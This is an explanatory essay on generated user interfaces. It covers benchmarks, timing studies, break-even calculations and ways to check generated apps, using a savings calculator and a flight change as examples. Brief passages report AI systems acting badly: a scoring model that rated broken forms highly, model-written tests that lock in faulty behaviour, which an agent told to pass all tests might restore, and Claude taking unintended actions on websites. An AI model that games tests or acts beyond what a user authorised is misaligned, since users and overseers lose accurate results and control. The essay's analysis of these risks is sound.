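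Across all nine models, GenUI-Harness scored 4.48 points higher than smolagents on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.37 to 6.59. Much of this lead comes from gpt-oss-120b, which did badly in smolagents but reached 50% in mini-swe-agent, another text framework. Without that model, the average lead over smolagents is 2.8 points. If each model instead uses its best text framework, the lead falls to 1.9 points, although choosing the best one after seeing the results slightly favours text. The frameworks also organise the agent's work differently, so some of the remaining lead may not come from the forms.

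The advantage in effort was larger. Among successful attempts, GenUI-Harness needed 36 to 43% fewer agent turns, because one form collected several details together.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Before training, it did worse with generated forms than with any of the text frameworks. The researchers then trained two copies, one as the tool agent and one as the coder, and Pass@3 rose from 9.33% to 58.00%.

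Most of the improvement came from imitation. Both copies learned from successful attempts by a larger model, which raised Avg@3 from 3.22% to 27.67%. The coder then trained by writing forms that another model scored. At first the scoring model sometimes gave high marks to plausible forms whose controls didn't work, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5 compare the scores with what happened in the database and revise the scoring rules. Avg@3 reached 36.00%.

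The trained system scored 58.00%, well above Claude Opus 5's 46.67% in the same harness, but the small model had trained on thousands of similar tasks with other databases. When the researchers let the trained coder write the forms for Opus 5, Opus 5's Avg@3 rose from 31.56% to 40.33%, higher than the small system's 36.00%. So training helped a small model write better forms than Opus 5 did, but Opus 5 used those forms better than the small system did.

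Avg@3 matters more to the traveller, who can't restore the airline's database and try again. Even a score of 40.33% means about three attempts in five ended with the wrong record or no change. Newer models would probably do better, but this is a poor result for software that changes bookings.

### Simulated customers and unusable forms

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated the customer in these attempts, and no people took part. It was given the customer's full goal, read the form's source code, and wrote a small program to click and type in the form. The researchers acknowledge that this may make it more capable than somebody who sees only the screen. It could also fail where a person would succeed, for example if a button is visible but lacks the hidden label that the program looks for.

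Of the 1,200 attempts by four systems that the researchers examined, 800 failed. In 52.0% of the failures, the simulated customer never completed a valid interaction with the form. In another 44.5%, the agent called the right tool, but the values it supplied or the resulting database didn't match what was expected. In the remaining 3.5%, the tool rejected the call.

Some forms prevented customers from giving the answer they wanted. One customer wanted to select two hotels, but the form allowed only one. Another wanted Premium Economy, but the form had fixed the cabin as Economy. Either customer could have typed the answer in a chat, an advantage of text that counting exchanges doesn't capture.

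Claude Opus 5 wrote the fewest unusable forms, 82 in 300 attempts, but had the most mismatches, at 124. Some mismatches, such as a list in a different order or a note in slightly different words, would hardly matter to a customer, so the true success rate is probably somewhat higher than the score.

### Exchanges with real people

In the same researchers' survey, six people completed 100 of the tasks. For each task, three people used a generated form and three typed their answers to the text version, giving 300 interactions of each kind. People could ask follow-up questions in either version, and an interaction ended when the agent had made the correct change to the database.

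People needed an average of 3.4 exchanges with text and 1.2 with a generated form, or about 65% fewer. The text version listed the details that were still missing, so people could have tried to answer several at once. They still needed more than three exchanges, which suggests that the form's advantage doesn't come only from comparing it with a chatbot that asks one question at a time. However, a single exchange with a form can involve many clicks, so the amount of work may not have fallen by as much.

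The survey also left out the forms most likely to fail. It included a task only if four different models each produced a working form in all three attempts. In the error analysis, the simulated customer had no valid interaction in 27% to 41% of attempts, depending on the system. The figure of 1.2 therefore covers only working forms, while a product would also produce some broken ones.

For 85 of the 100 tasks, at least two of the three reviewers who used the form judged the wait acceptable. The researchers don't report how many seconds the waits lasted, so we can't tell from this result whether the forms were faster. The reviewers earned $30 an hour, and people may be more patient when they are paid to wait than when they are in a hurry.

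### Experiments that timed people

The clearest time saving comes from a system that modifies existing software. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested DOMSteer in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*. DOMSteer is a browser extension that adds help to the web page someone is already using. It can highlight a button, put an explanation next to a control, or move related items together.

Twelve people each did four tasks with DOMSteer and four with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, whose chat assistant answers in a panel beside the page. Half the tasks used a program for exploring data with charts, and half used a page for building small neural networks. Tasks took an average of 181.7 seconds with DOMSteer and 241.5 seconds with the chat assistant, a statistically significant difference. People completed 100% of the tasks correctly with DOMSteer and 91.7% with the chat assistant, but this difference was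 not significant.

One task was to find the most fuel-efficient car in a chart. The chat assistant sensibly suggested sorting the cars, but people struggled to find the small, unlabelled sort icon. Some compared only the cars they could see without scrolling and gave the wrong answer. Help shown on the icon itself removes this problem without replacing the program.

Hao and colleagues also had ChatGPT Atlas do the tasks by itself. It was significantly faster than people using either assistant, but it got only 79.2% of the tasks right. For a flight change, most people would rather spend three minutes than accept a one-in-five chance of the wrong result.

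DOMSteer is quick partly because it seldom generates help on the spot. When someone first opens it on a new program, it spends three to five minutes analyzing the program, then about 95 seconds preparing 120 pieces of help. In a separate test, choosing from this collection was 11.8 times faster than generating new help for each request, but a model that judged the results gave the prepared help a lower score, 8.38 out of 10 compared with 8.96. An airline could do the same for flight changes by preparing common forms in advance and generating a new one only when none fits.

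A second experiment found no time saving. In *GenComUI* (2025), Ge, Hu and colleagues had 20 people use speech to instruct an office robot in tasks such as meeting a visitor and guiding them through several rooms. With GenComUI, the robot's screen showed a map on which a model drew routes, labels and symbols as the person spoke. In the comparison condition, the screen showed only a face, and people had the same map on paper.

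The median time was 6 minutes 47 seconds with the generated drawings and 5 minutes 26 seconds without them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the drawings may not have slowed people down, but they produced no visible gain in speed. The median number of spoken turns was 11 in both conditions, and everyone completed the tasks. These measurements don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that GenComUI, the version with drawings, significantly improves efficiency and accuracy in complex tasks. Nineteen of the 20 people still preferred it.

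One likely reason is that the drawings showed what the robot had understood but didn't collect answers. A person who spotted a mistake on the map couldn't drag the route to another room and had to correct it by voice. Several participants asked for a way to edit the map directly. A generated flight form can save exchanges because the traveller answers on the form itself, which a generated picture of next week's flights wouldn't allow.

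Setup time matters too. *TaskArtisan* (Chen and Pavel, 2026) compared Claude's Artifacts with a system for building and linking small analysis tools. Twelve professionals acted as advisers recommending colleges or careers to three students. They analysed the first student's options from scratch, then repeated the analysis for the other two.

| | TaskArtisan | Claude Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 21.1 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
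| Two further students | 4.3 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Total | 25.3 minutes | 21.9 minutes |
| People who completed every step | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The difference in total time was not significant. Setting up the tools took about seven minutes longer, but each further student then took about 1.75 minutes less, so an adviser would need roughly four repeats to recover the time. If the saving stayed the same, an adviser with thirty students would save most of an hour. Chat would be better for a single student, and seven participants said the tools were unnecessary for a quick, one-off analysis.

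Claude Artifacts can also generate interfaces, so this experiment compares reusable tools with a chat that can make interfaces, not with a plain-text chat. Chen and Pavel's earlier interviews show another way to lose time. A teacher generated a dashboard to analyse feedback, then found that she had to enter every piece by hand.

### How long generation takes

Open-ended generation can still be slow. Google's research system often takes a minute or two. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026), a review of work on online selling, describes a study in which rewriting whole web pages for people who use screen readers took one to five minutes per page. Each session used about 220,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The review calls such a delay "a regression, not an improvement" for someone who browses quickly with a screen reader.

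Current models can write a simpler page much faster. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (Huang, 2026) reports a test in which models wrote 20 interactive explanations of subjects such as pendulums and search algorithms. Each model wrote every explanation three times as an ordinary web page and three times as a declarative description for a prepared program to play. The table shows the median generation times and the average cost of a web page at list prices.

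| Model | Web page | Declarative description | Cost of a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.1 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 7.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.6 seconds | 18.4 seconds | 3.6 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.6 seconds | 28.0 seconds | 0.3 cents |

These pages needed no web searches or pictures, and Huang set the models to low reasoning effort, so the times are close to a best case for a complete page. A flight form would also need time for airline look-ups, although a chat agent has to make most of those too.

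The declarative descriptions were much shorter, but none of the models produced them significantly faster. The Claude models spent more time reasoning before they wrote a description. Opus 5.5, for instance, reasoned before 51 of its 60 descriptions but only 9 of its 60 web pages. Huang suggests the unfamiliar format may be part of the reason, since the models had learned it only from their instructions.

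Huang also tested Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, on a single consumer graphics card. With reasoning on, it took 104 seconds to generate a web page and 95 to generate a description. With reasoning off, the times fell to 29 and 18 seconds, so the shorter format did save time here. But only 3% of those descriptions passed all the content tests, even after a chance to repair them, compared with 40% of the web pages.

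A declarative flight form might take less than 20 seconds. Huang's descriptions had to specify a whole animation and how to calculate it, whereas a form that uses a familiar catalogue of components may need only a few lines for each control. *Macaron-V1* (2026) reports about 672 output tokens for interfaces that reuse ready-made components and 1,224 for ordinary web pages, across 48 examples. Huang points out that this comparison didn't control for quality.

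Streaming shows an interface while the model is still writing it, which shortens the wait without making the model faster. Leviathan and colleagues estimate that it cuts the wait for Google's pages by about half. Macaron-V1's developers report that the first part of an interactive screen appeared up to six times sooner when they combined streaming with components and a version of the model that doesn't reason first.

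A model can start streaming its output only when it has finished reasoning. In Huang's test, Opus 5.5 began writing web pages after a median of 0.9 seconds and descriptions after 5.3 seconds. A traveller might therefore see the first part of a web page sooner than the first part of a description, even though both take equally long to finish.

*Solaris* (2026) describes a model that generates an interface as live 720p video, without writing code. The video responds in real time, so users don't have to wait for a page. Its developers note that keeping text and layout consistent has historically been difficult in generated video, and small errors accumulate over a long session. If a departure time changed slightly from one moment to the next, for example, that would cancel out any gain in speed.

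### The break-even point

A simple calculation shows how long a form can take to appear before chat becomes faster. Suppose a task takes n exchanges in a chat. In each one, the person waits a seconds for the model and spends b seconds reading and typing. With a generated interface, the task takes m exchanges, each with g seconds of generation and u seconds of use. The generated interface is faster when

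```
m(g + u) < n(a + b)
```

or, rearranged to give the longest acceptable generation time,

```
g < n(a + b)/m − u
```

The survey gives n = 3.4 messages for chat and m = 1.2 forms for the generated interface. It didn't report times, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the model answers a message in 5 seconds, the person spends 20 seconds on each message, and each form takes 30 seconds to fill in. The chat then takes 3.4 × 25 = 85 seconds, and the generated interface is faster if each form appears in less than about 41 seconds (85 ÷ 1.2 − 30).

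By this estimate, the Claude models' web pages would be fast enough, at 14 to 22 seconds. A page that takes a minute would be too slow, unless streaming lets the person start after 30 seconds. A page that takes two minutes would lose even with streaming. The result depends heavily on the assumed times, however:

| Situation | Change to the numbers | The form wins if it appears within |
|---|---|---|
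| Starting example | None | 41 seconds |
| Slow typing, perhaps on a phone | b = 35 | 83 seconds |
| Quick replies on both sides | a = 2, b = 10 | 4 seconds |
| A form that takes longer to fill in | u = 60 | 11 seconds |
| More follow-up after the form | m = 1.7 | 20 seconds |
| One long message answers everything | n = 1, b = 45 | 12 seconds |
| A question that needs one exchange | n = 1, m = 1 | Never |

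In the last case, a traveller asks whether Friday's flight leaves before noon. The chat takes 25 seconds, so an interface that takes 30 seconds to use is slower even if it appears instantly. An interface that someone could read in 10 seconds would be faster than the chat if it appeared in under 15 seconds, but a sentence would do just as well as an interface that simple.

The formula assumes that every follow-up needs a new interface. If the form appears once and people deal with any remaining questions in ordinary messages, the limit in the starting example rises from 41 to 50 seconds.

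It also assumes that the form works. Let f be the chance that a person fills in the form, discovers that it can't do what they need, and then has to complete the whole task by chat. The condition becomes

```
g < (1 − f) × n(a + b)/m − u
```

If f is 27%, the lowest rate of unusable forms in the error analysis, the limit falls from 41 to 22 seconds, which leaves Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 almost no margin. People might be able to use some of the forms that the simulated customer could not, so 27% may be too high. But even a 10% failure rate would reduce the limit to 34 seconds, so making forms more reliable may save as much time as generating them faster.

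How much attention a task requires also matters, not just how long it takes. Someone who requests a form can look away for the 30 seconds it takes to appear, whereas a chat requires their attention every few seconds. But while waiting for the form, they may assume that nothing is happening and give up.

Being able to reuse the interface makes the biggest difference to whether it saves time. If a traveller uses the same form for five trips, they wait for it to be generated only once, and the break-even wait in the starting example rises to about 204 seconds. A page that takes three minutes to generate would then save a little time overall, as long as it fetches current flights on each use and still works on the fifth trip.

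## Whether a generated application can be checked

Suppose someone plans to put 10,000 into a savings account for 20 years at 6% interest and asks an assistant for a calculator. The model writes a page with sliders for the deposit, the rate and the number of years, and a large figure underneath. Depending on how the model writes the code, that figure could be either of these:

```
interest added yearly:    10,000 × (1 + 0.06)^20      = 32,071
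interest added monthly:   10,000 × (1 + 0.06/12)^240  = 33,102
```

The two pages can look identical except for the figure, so the saver can tell which calculation a page used only if it shows its assumption. Even then, the right answer depends on what the bank means by 6%. If the bank adds a twelfth of 6% every month, the balance will be 33,102. If 6% is the growth over a year with compounding included, which American banks quote as the annual percentage yield, the balance will be 32,071.

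### The cost of checking something used once

If an airline spends 40 hours testing a booking page that a million customers use, that is about a seventh of a second of testing per customer. The savings calculator has only one user, who may close it after two minutes, and nobody else can warn the saver about a fault in it.

Text is easier to check in one respect, because everything the model has claimed is there to read. If each of the calculator's three sliders has 100 positions, the page can show a million results, but only one at a time. Most people can't read the code that produces them.

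Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, measured how long a thorough check takes. They used three coding tools, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, to build five web applications, three times each. The applications ranged from a note manager to a system that runs jobs in the background. The researchers installed each one, clicked through it by hand, sent requests to its server, restarted it to see whether the data survived, and ran the tests the agent had written.

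This took an average of about 12 minutes per project, while the agents took between 6.5 and 14 minutes to build one. The projects averaged 2.2 errors each, and about half of all errors were in the tests. Marceca and colleagues got every application to meet its requirements, usually after one or two rounds of corrections.

Most of these results come from Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model. When the researchers repeated the note manager test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the three tools made no errors, and checking took 4 to 6 minutes instead of 14 to 19. Newer models would probably reduce this further, but even four minutes is too long to spend checking a form that saves a traveller half a minute. The researchers also had a detailed list of requirements to check against, which someone who asks for a savings calculator in one sentence does not have.

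### Data, calculation and revision

A generated application can be right or wrong in three separate ways.

The data on the screen should match their source. Suppose the model took the 6% from an old web page and the bank now pays 5.6%. With monthly compounding, the saver would end up with 30,569. The calculator would show about 2,500 too much even though its formula was correct.

The application should also do the calculation the user needs. A page can use the bank's current rate and still give the wrong result if it adds interest yearly instead of monthly.

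Finally, a revision should preserve the user's earlier requests. Suppose the saver accepts the monthly version and asks the model to add a deposit of 100 at the end of every month. The correct new balance is 79,306. If the model rewrites the page and goes back to yearly compounding, adding each year's deposits at the end of the year, the page will show 76,214. That is still higher than the previous balance, as the saver expected, so the change in compounding is easy to miss.

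### Screens and saved records that disagree

LiveUIBench, Zhang and colleagues' test of continued use, provides the most evidence on whether the screen matches the data behind it. Its 500 tasks use simulated versions of nine services, including Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. In a typical task, the user requests an application, submits something through it, changes the request, and later reopens the application. An agent runs the application throughout, interpreting and carrying out each submission. The tasks have 10,590 checks in total, and a task counts as complete only if all of its checks pass.

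The table shows the five models that completed the most tasks.

| Model | Applications that opened correctly | Checks passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 491 of 500 | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 496 of 500 | 73.4% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 395 of 500 | 61.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 463 of 500 | 65.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 483 of 500 | 71.1% | 11.4% |

Seeing an application open with the right controls is therefore little evidence that it will work to the end. The share of checks passed isn't a good guide either, since GPT-5.6-sol passed more checks than Kimi K3 but completed fewer tasks. There were 339 tasks that none of the 17 models completed. The survey included no Claude or GPT-6 models, and each model had one attempt, so current systems might do considerably better.

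Zhang and colleagues also compared the screen with the service's record at individual steps. There were 10,185 steps with checks on both and no recorded error:

| | Record passed | Record failed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen passed | 2,903 | 1,351 |
| Screen failed | 2,305 | 3,626 |

In 32% of the cases where the screen passed its checks, the record failed its own checks. The opposite mismatch, where the record passed but the screen failed, was more common. If a traveller's flight has changed but the screen shows no change, the traveller may well submit the form again.

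These figures are limited evidence of what users would see. The survey triggered the applications' actions directly instead of clicking on the screen, and it checked the record for the expected calls and changes but did not examine every saved value.

Zhang and colleagues examined the values in a few cases. In one, a user of an application for a wetland sensor asked for medium priority. The screen showed "Normal", which most people would take to mean medium, but the saved priority was low. This wrong value persisted after the user refreshed the page and after they reopened the application.

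Marceca and colleagues, by contrast, found no errors in how their applications stored data. These were standalone programs with detailed specifications, and most had simple storage of their own. This suggests that models have largely learned to make a program save its own data, and that the harder part is keeping a screen consistent with another service's records, as an application for changing flights must do.

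### Five versions of the same page

*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models revise pages they have generated. Each of its 150 tasks was a request for a page followed by four requests to change it. For each change, the model received its previous code and had to return the complete new page. A second model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, operated the page in a browser and then graded its appearance, whether it worked, and whether the first model's description matched what the page did. To pass, a page needed at least 4 out of 5 on all three. On a sample of 240 pages, the grades agreed with the majority of three human judges 86.7% of the time.

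The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 74.9% of the steps but got through all five in only 37.3% of the tasks. The averages for the eight models were 42.7% and 11.8%. If each step were an independent chance of 74.9%, Opus would complete five in a row

```
0.749^5 = 0.236
```

or about 24% of the time. It did better than that because failures bunched together, perhaps in the harder tasks. So a user whose first two versions work has some reason for optimism about the third, though not much for certainty. After a version that passed, the next one from Opus passed 83.6% of the time.

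Peng and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a working page was followed by a failing one. In 58, the new version broke something that had worked before. In the other 52, the old features still worked but the new feature didn't. In a chat, by contrast, a bad second answer leaves the first one intact further up the screen. A host could give generated pages the same advantage by keeping all earlier versions and letting the user return to any of them.

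Pages that had to read and change records through outside tools were the hardest. No model completed all five steps in more than 20% of those tasks. The outside services were simulated, so the models didn't have to handle outages or expired logins.

In the study, Opus also built a simulator that calculated its results incorrectly. It showed a drone trying to hold its position in the wind, and the user could change a control setting and press "Run Gust Test" to see how the drone responded. The model operating the page tried settings of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and every test gave the same results: an overshoot of 100.0%, a settling time of 10.00 seconds and a final error of 5.000 metres. The page scored 5 out of 5 for appearance, and a person who ran the test only once would have had no reason to doubt the results.

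This type of fault was common. Peng and colleagues sorted 2,750 failed pages by their main problem. In 586, some values didn't update when others changed, and in 460, controls that looked usable weren't connected to anything. Together, these two problems made up 38% of the failures.

### Rules that a user can state by clicking

Programmers can catch a disconnected control by reading the code. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe a way for non-programmers to do it. They first had two models and a commercial app builder called Lovable each make four applications and revise them three times. They found 23 faults that the applications gave no sign of. In all three image galleries, for example, clicking a small picture opened a different one. The galleries also stored favourites by position instead of by picture, so reloading the page could change which pictures were marked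 as favourites.

With FlowCheck, the user clicks on a control and then on whatever it should change. The program turns this into a rule. For the savings calculator, a rule could look like this:

```
P( w(balance, sources={r(deposit), r(rate), r(years)}) | A(rateSlider) ) = 1
```

Here A is the user's action, w means the page writes a value and r means it reads one. Under the rule, the page must use the deposit, the rate and the years to update the balance whenever the user moves the rate slider. The 1 means this must happen on every path through the code, and a 0 would mean it must never happen. FlowCheck searches the code for a path that breaks the rule, without running the page, so the same code and rule always give the same result.

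To test FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues built four applications modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack and introduced 30 faults. FlowCheck found all 30 with no false alarms. Three models asked to find bugs in the same code did worse. The best result was 26, from Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed instructions. Sometimes a model identified a fault but then dismissed it, as when one called a skipped update "dead code, not a defect".

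All 30 faults violated rules that FlowCheck can express, so a perfect score shows that it works as designed. FlowCheck could fully cover only 11 of the 23 faults in its makers' earlier study. It also can't fully check pages built with popular frameworks such as React, and no one has tested whether ordinary users can write good rules with it.

FlowCheck traces where a value comes from but doesn't check the arithmetic. Both versions of the savings calculator would satisfy the rule above, because both use the deposit, the rate and the years. FlowCheck would catch a rate slider that changed nothing, but it would miss a calculator that compounded interest yearly instead of monthly.

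### What each method of checking misses

The table applies six methods to four possible faults in the savings calculator. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from an experiment.

| Method | Outdated interest rate | Wrong compounding | Monthly setting lost in a revision | Slider that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the code | No | No | Only if older tests are still in use | Sometimes |
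| FlowCheck's rules | No | No | No | Yes |
| A second model as judge | If it looks up the rate | If it knows what the bank does | If it compares the versions | If it operates the page |
| Trying an input with a known result | No | Yes | Yes, if the user repeats the trial | Yes |
| A visible formula and source | If the user follows the source | If the user knows which is right | If the user reads it again | No |
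| Ready-made, tested parts | No | No, but the choice is easier to show | Less likely to happen | Only inside the part |

An automatic test is a short program that runs code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Agents can write these tests in seconds, but somebody has to know the expected result. If a model writes the calculator that adds interest yearly and then bases the test on that code, the expected result will be 32,071. The code will pass, but both the code and the test will be wrong for a saver whose bank adds interest monthly.

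Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models. They collected faulty programs that the models had written, leaving out those whose faults were easy to detect. Tests that the models wrote before any code caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code, so most faults went undetected either way. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help.

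Bad tests can also make a fault harder to fix. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) introduced faults into 145 past code changes from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They then had a model write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that required a fault still did. If the saver later asks for monthly compounding, the corrected page will fail a test like this, and an agent told to make all tests pass might put the error back.

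A common measure of test quality is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In the note managers that Marceca and colleagues made with the newer model, the tests covered 96% to nearly 100% of the server's code, up from about half. This is progress, but a test can run every line of the savings formula and still require the wrong balance. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that coverage of faulty code doesn't necessarily show whether the tests will catch the fault.

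It would be better to take a test's expected results from the user's request. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library, without seeing the code. Their results matched the requirements more closely than they matched what the code did. But the researchers had derived each requirement from the known fix, and a user's request can be less exact. "Savings at 6%" doesn't specify how often the bank adds interest, so a test based on it would still contain a guess, and asking the saver would be more useful than writing the test.

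**A second model as judge.** A judge can read the request, the code and the screen together, and it can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. But it needs to see how the page behaves in use, which helped much more than a screenshot in a test by Peng and colleagues. They gave their judge 240 pages, half of them faulty. It classified 87.5% correctly with all the evidence, 78.3% without the screenshot, and only 55.0% without the record of another model using the page. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

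A judge may also share the builder's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Suppose one page in ten has the wrong formula and the judge misses one in five of those. Then 2% of pages get through with a wrong formula. If the judge instead shares the builder's assumption about compounding in half of the faulty cases, and misses all of those plus one in five of the rest, the figure rises to 6%. Judges can also overrate forms that don't work, as GenUI-Harness's scoring model did at first. It would be better to have a model from another developer operate the page than to have the builder review its own code.

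**Known results.** The saver can set the calculator to one year, for which the answers are easy to work out:

```
interest added yearly:    10,600
interest added monthly:   10,617
```

This takes a few seconds and shows which calculation the page uses. Setting the rate to zero wouldn't help, because both versions would then show 10,000. The saver has to pick an input for which the right and wrong versions give different results, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what might be wrong. A host could run a set of these tests on every financial page before showing it.

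A flight change can be checked by rereading the booking from the airline afterwards and comparing it with what the traveller submitted. UI-TAU Bench compares whole databases in much the same way. Rereading the booking catches a change to the wrong flight, but only after it has happened, unless the airline provides a test copy of its system.

**Visible formulas and sources.** A line such as "6% a year, interest added monthly" is easy to add and lets the saver question an assumption that would otherwise be hidden. A link to the bank's current rates lets the saver check the data. The saver still has to read the line and know which compounding applies. The same model also writes both the line and the code, so the two can differ. A host could reduce this risk by displaying the formula that runs, as a spreadsheet does when someone clicks on a cell.

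**Tested parts.** A prepared component can also be a calculation, such as a savings function that the host's developers have already tested:

```
savings(deposit = 10000, rate = 0.06, years = 20, times_per_year = 12)
```

The model can still choose 1 where it should have chosen 12, but the choice is now a separate value that the host can display beside the result and carry over to the next version of the page. This is probably the best protection for common calculations, though it doesn't help with unusual requests that nobody has built a part for.

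None of these methods is enough alone, but some combinations take little effort. For the savings calculator, a tested function, a visible compounding setting and a link to the bank's rates would deal with most of the danger without requiring the saver to read code. For a page with novel logic, such as the drone simulator, the host would need to have a model operate the controls and check that the results change. A proper check would lengthen the wait, so a page that is generated quickly may still reach the user slowly.

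### The reply that nobody checks chat answers either

Defenders of generated applications can fairly say that a chat answer of "you will have 33,102" has been checked no more than the calculator has. Most people who receive it won't work out 1.005 to the power of 240. The comparison should be between a page and a chat answer that both include some way to check the result.

A written derivation shows which formula the model chose. If the reply includes "10,000 × (1 + 0.06/12)^240", the saver can see that it assumes monthly interest and can enter the expression into any calculator. The derivation is useful even if the model arrived at the number another way, because the saver can check it independently. But it covers only one case, and if the saver asks about 15 years, the model produces a new answer that may contain a new mistake.

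Controls let the user test how an application behaves. Trying three settings was enough to show that the drone simulator was faulty, and it required no knowledge of drones. Because the page's code stays the same while the user moves the sliders, a correct result for one year is some evidence that the result for 20 years is correct too, though the code could treat longer periods differently. Ordinary chat replies have no comparable link between them. However, moving a slider doesn't show why the balance is what it is.

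Experimental evidence suggests that interactivity and visible reasoning work well together. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked students to check ten solutions each to school mathematics problems and find any wrong step. They analysed results from 125 students. Some read an ordinary written derivation. Others used a page generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that presented the same steps as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram.

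| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Written derivation | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have been right 90% of the time. Finding the wrong step is therefore a better measure than the accuracy of the judgements, and students did this 19 percentage points better with the diagram than with plain text. They were no slower with the interactive versions.

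But every student could see the reasoning, and the formats were all designed to contain the same steps. The result therefore supports generating pages that explain a calculation, but not pages that show only sliders and a balance, which give the user less to inspect than the written derivation did.

People may also be less likely to check a page that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude. In the 12.3% that produced something such as an app, document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They were also 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, even though they gave more detailed instructions. These differences are small and don't show that the finished look caused them. Someone who asks for a game has few facts to check, and some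 users may have tested their apps outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

A generated calculator can be easier to check than a chat answer if it shows its formula and lets the saver try a one-year deposit, but the chat answer can be easier to check if only it gives the formula. Since a page can easily include the derivation, a host has little reason to accept a page without it. For the flight change, a derivation would help the traveller check the fare difference, but it wouldn't show whether pressing "Review change" only opens a summary or books the seat.

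## When a generated button does something unintended

When a model writes a page for the flight change, it writes each button's label separately from the code that runs when the traveller presses the button. The two may not match if the model makes a mistake, even with no attacker involved.

Researchers don't appear to have measured how often this happens to real people. The closest evidence comes from tests with simulated customers in *When Interfaces Speak*. The agent never called the wrong tool, but the values or the resulting record often didn't match what the test expected. Getting a detail wrong may therefore be more common than taking the wrong action. However, GenUI-Harness's buttons only send values to an agent, which then makes the tool call, so its results are weak evidence about buttons that call a tool directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations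 and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, but those cases did not involve generated interfaces.

### From the label to the booking

Suppose the traveller has found a flight on Tuesday at 18:10 that costs $80 more. They want to check with a colleague before paying, so they ask the assistant to keep the price for now. The model adds this button:

```
<button onclick="holdFare()">Hold fare</button>

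function holdFare() {
  callTool("change_booking", {
    booking: "K7R2QM",
    flight:  selectedFlight,
    seat:    "14C",
    payment: "card"
  });
}
```

The first line contains the label, and the rest is the handler, the function that runs when somebody presses the button. The handler's name, `holdFare`, would reassure a programmer who skimmed the code, but it requests a booking change. A model could easily write this if the airline has no tool for holding a fare and `change_booking` is the closest one. A traveller who presses the button to avoid committing to the flight ends up buying it.

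A button can perform the right action with the wrong values. If the model has written seat 14C, which costs $40 extra, into the handler, the button will submit 14C even when the user picks another seat on the map. The form in *When Interfaces Speak* that fixed the cabin as Economy had the same fault.

*Morae* (2025) describes an agent that is more open about its defaults. If someone asks for the fastest flight between two cities without giving dates or a travel class, the agent pauses, lists the missing details, and tells the user which defaults it has set. It then generates controls for changing them. A flight form could also leave every paid option unselected.

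Prices go out of date too. If the page has been open for twenty minutes, the fare difference may have risen from $80 to $140. The code above sends no price, so the airline would charge whatever the change costs at that moment. If the code sent $80 as a limit, the airline could refuse the change and return the new price.

Pressing the button sends the host a message requesting a tool call. The message contains the tool's name and four values but not the words "Hold fare", so the host can't detect the contradiction unless it also inspects the page. If the traveller double-clicks, the host receives two messages. Repeating the flight change does no harm, but the traveller's card could be charged twice.

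After the form comes back, GenUI-Harness's agent can look up missing details, which is useful for an internal flight number. But suppose the form didn't ask how the traveller wants to pay. The agent's instructions forbid making up values, but they also require it to finish with a valid tool call and allow no second round of questions. If the call needs a payment method, the agent may well choose the card, even though the traveller has a voucher that expires in March. A product could avoid this by letting the agent ask a follow-up question.

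Finally, the airline's server changes the booking and sends back the result. If that reply gets lost, the page may show an error even though the flight has changed, and the traveller may try again. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server*, a guide for developers, recommends that the server check the request, make the change and return the updated record, which the page then displays. A page that shows "Flight changed" as soon as somebody presses the button is reporting success before the server has confirmed it.

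### What the click authorises

What a click authorises depends on what the person could see and understand when they clicked. If a traveller presses a button labelled "Hold fare" and it buys the ticket, they have agreed to a hold but haven't authorised the purchase, even if the log reads "user clicked".

Values that never appeared on the screen are harder to judge. A reasonable test is whether a different value could have changed the traveller's mind. By that test, the agent can fill in an internal flight number without asking, provided it belongs to the 18:10 flight. But submitting the form doesn't authorise the agent to decide on the $40 seat or choose between card and voucher, because those could affect the traveller's decision.

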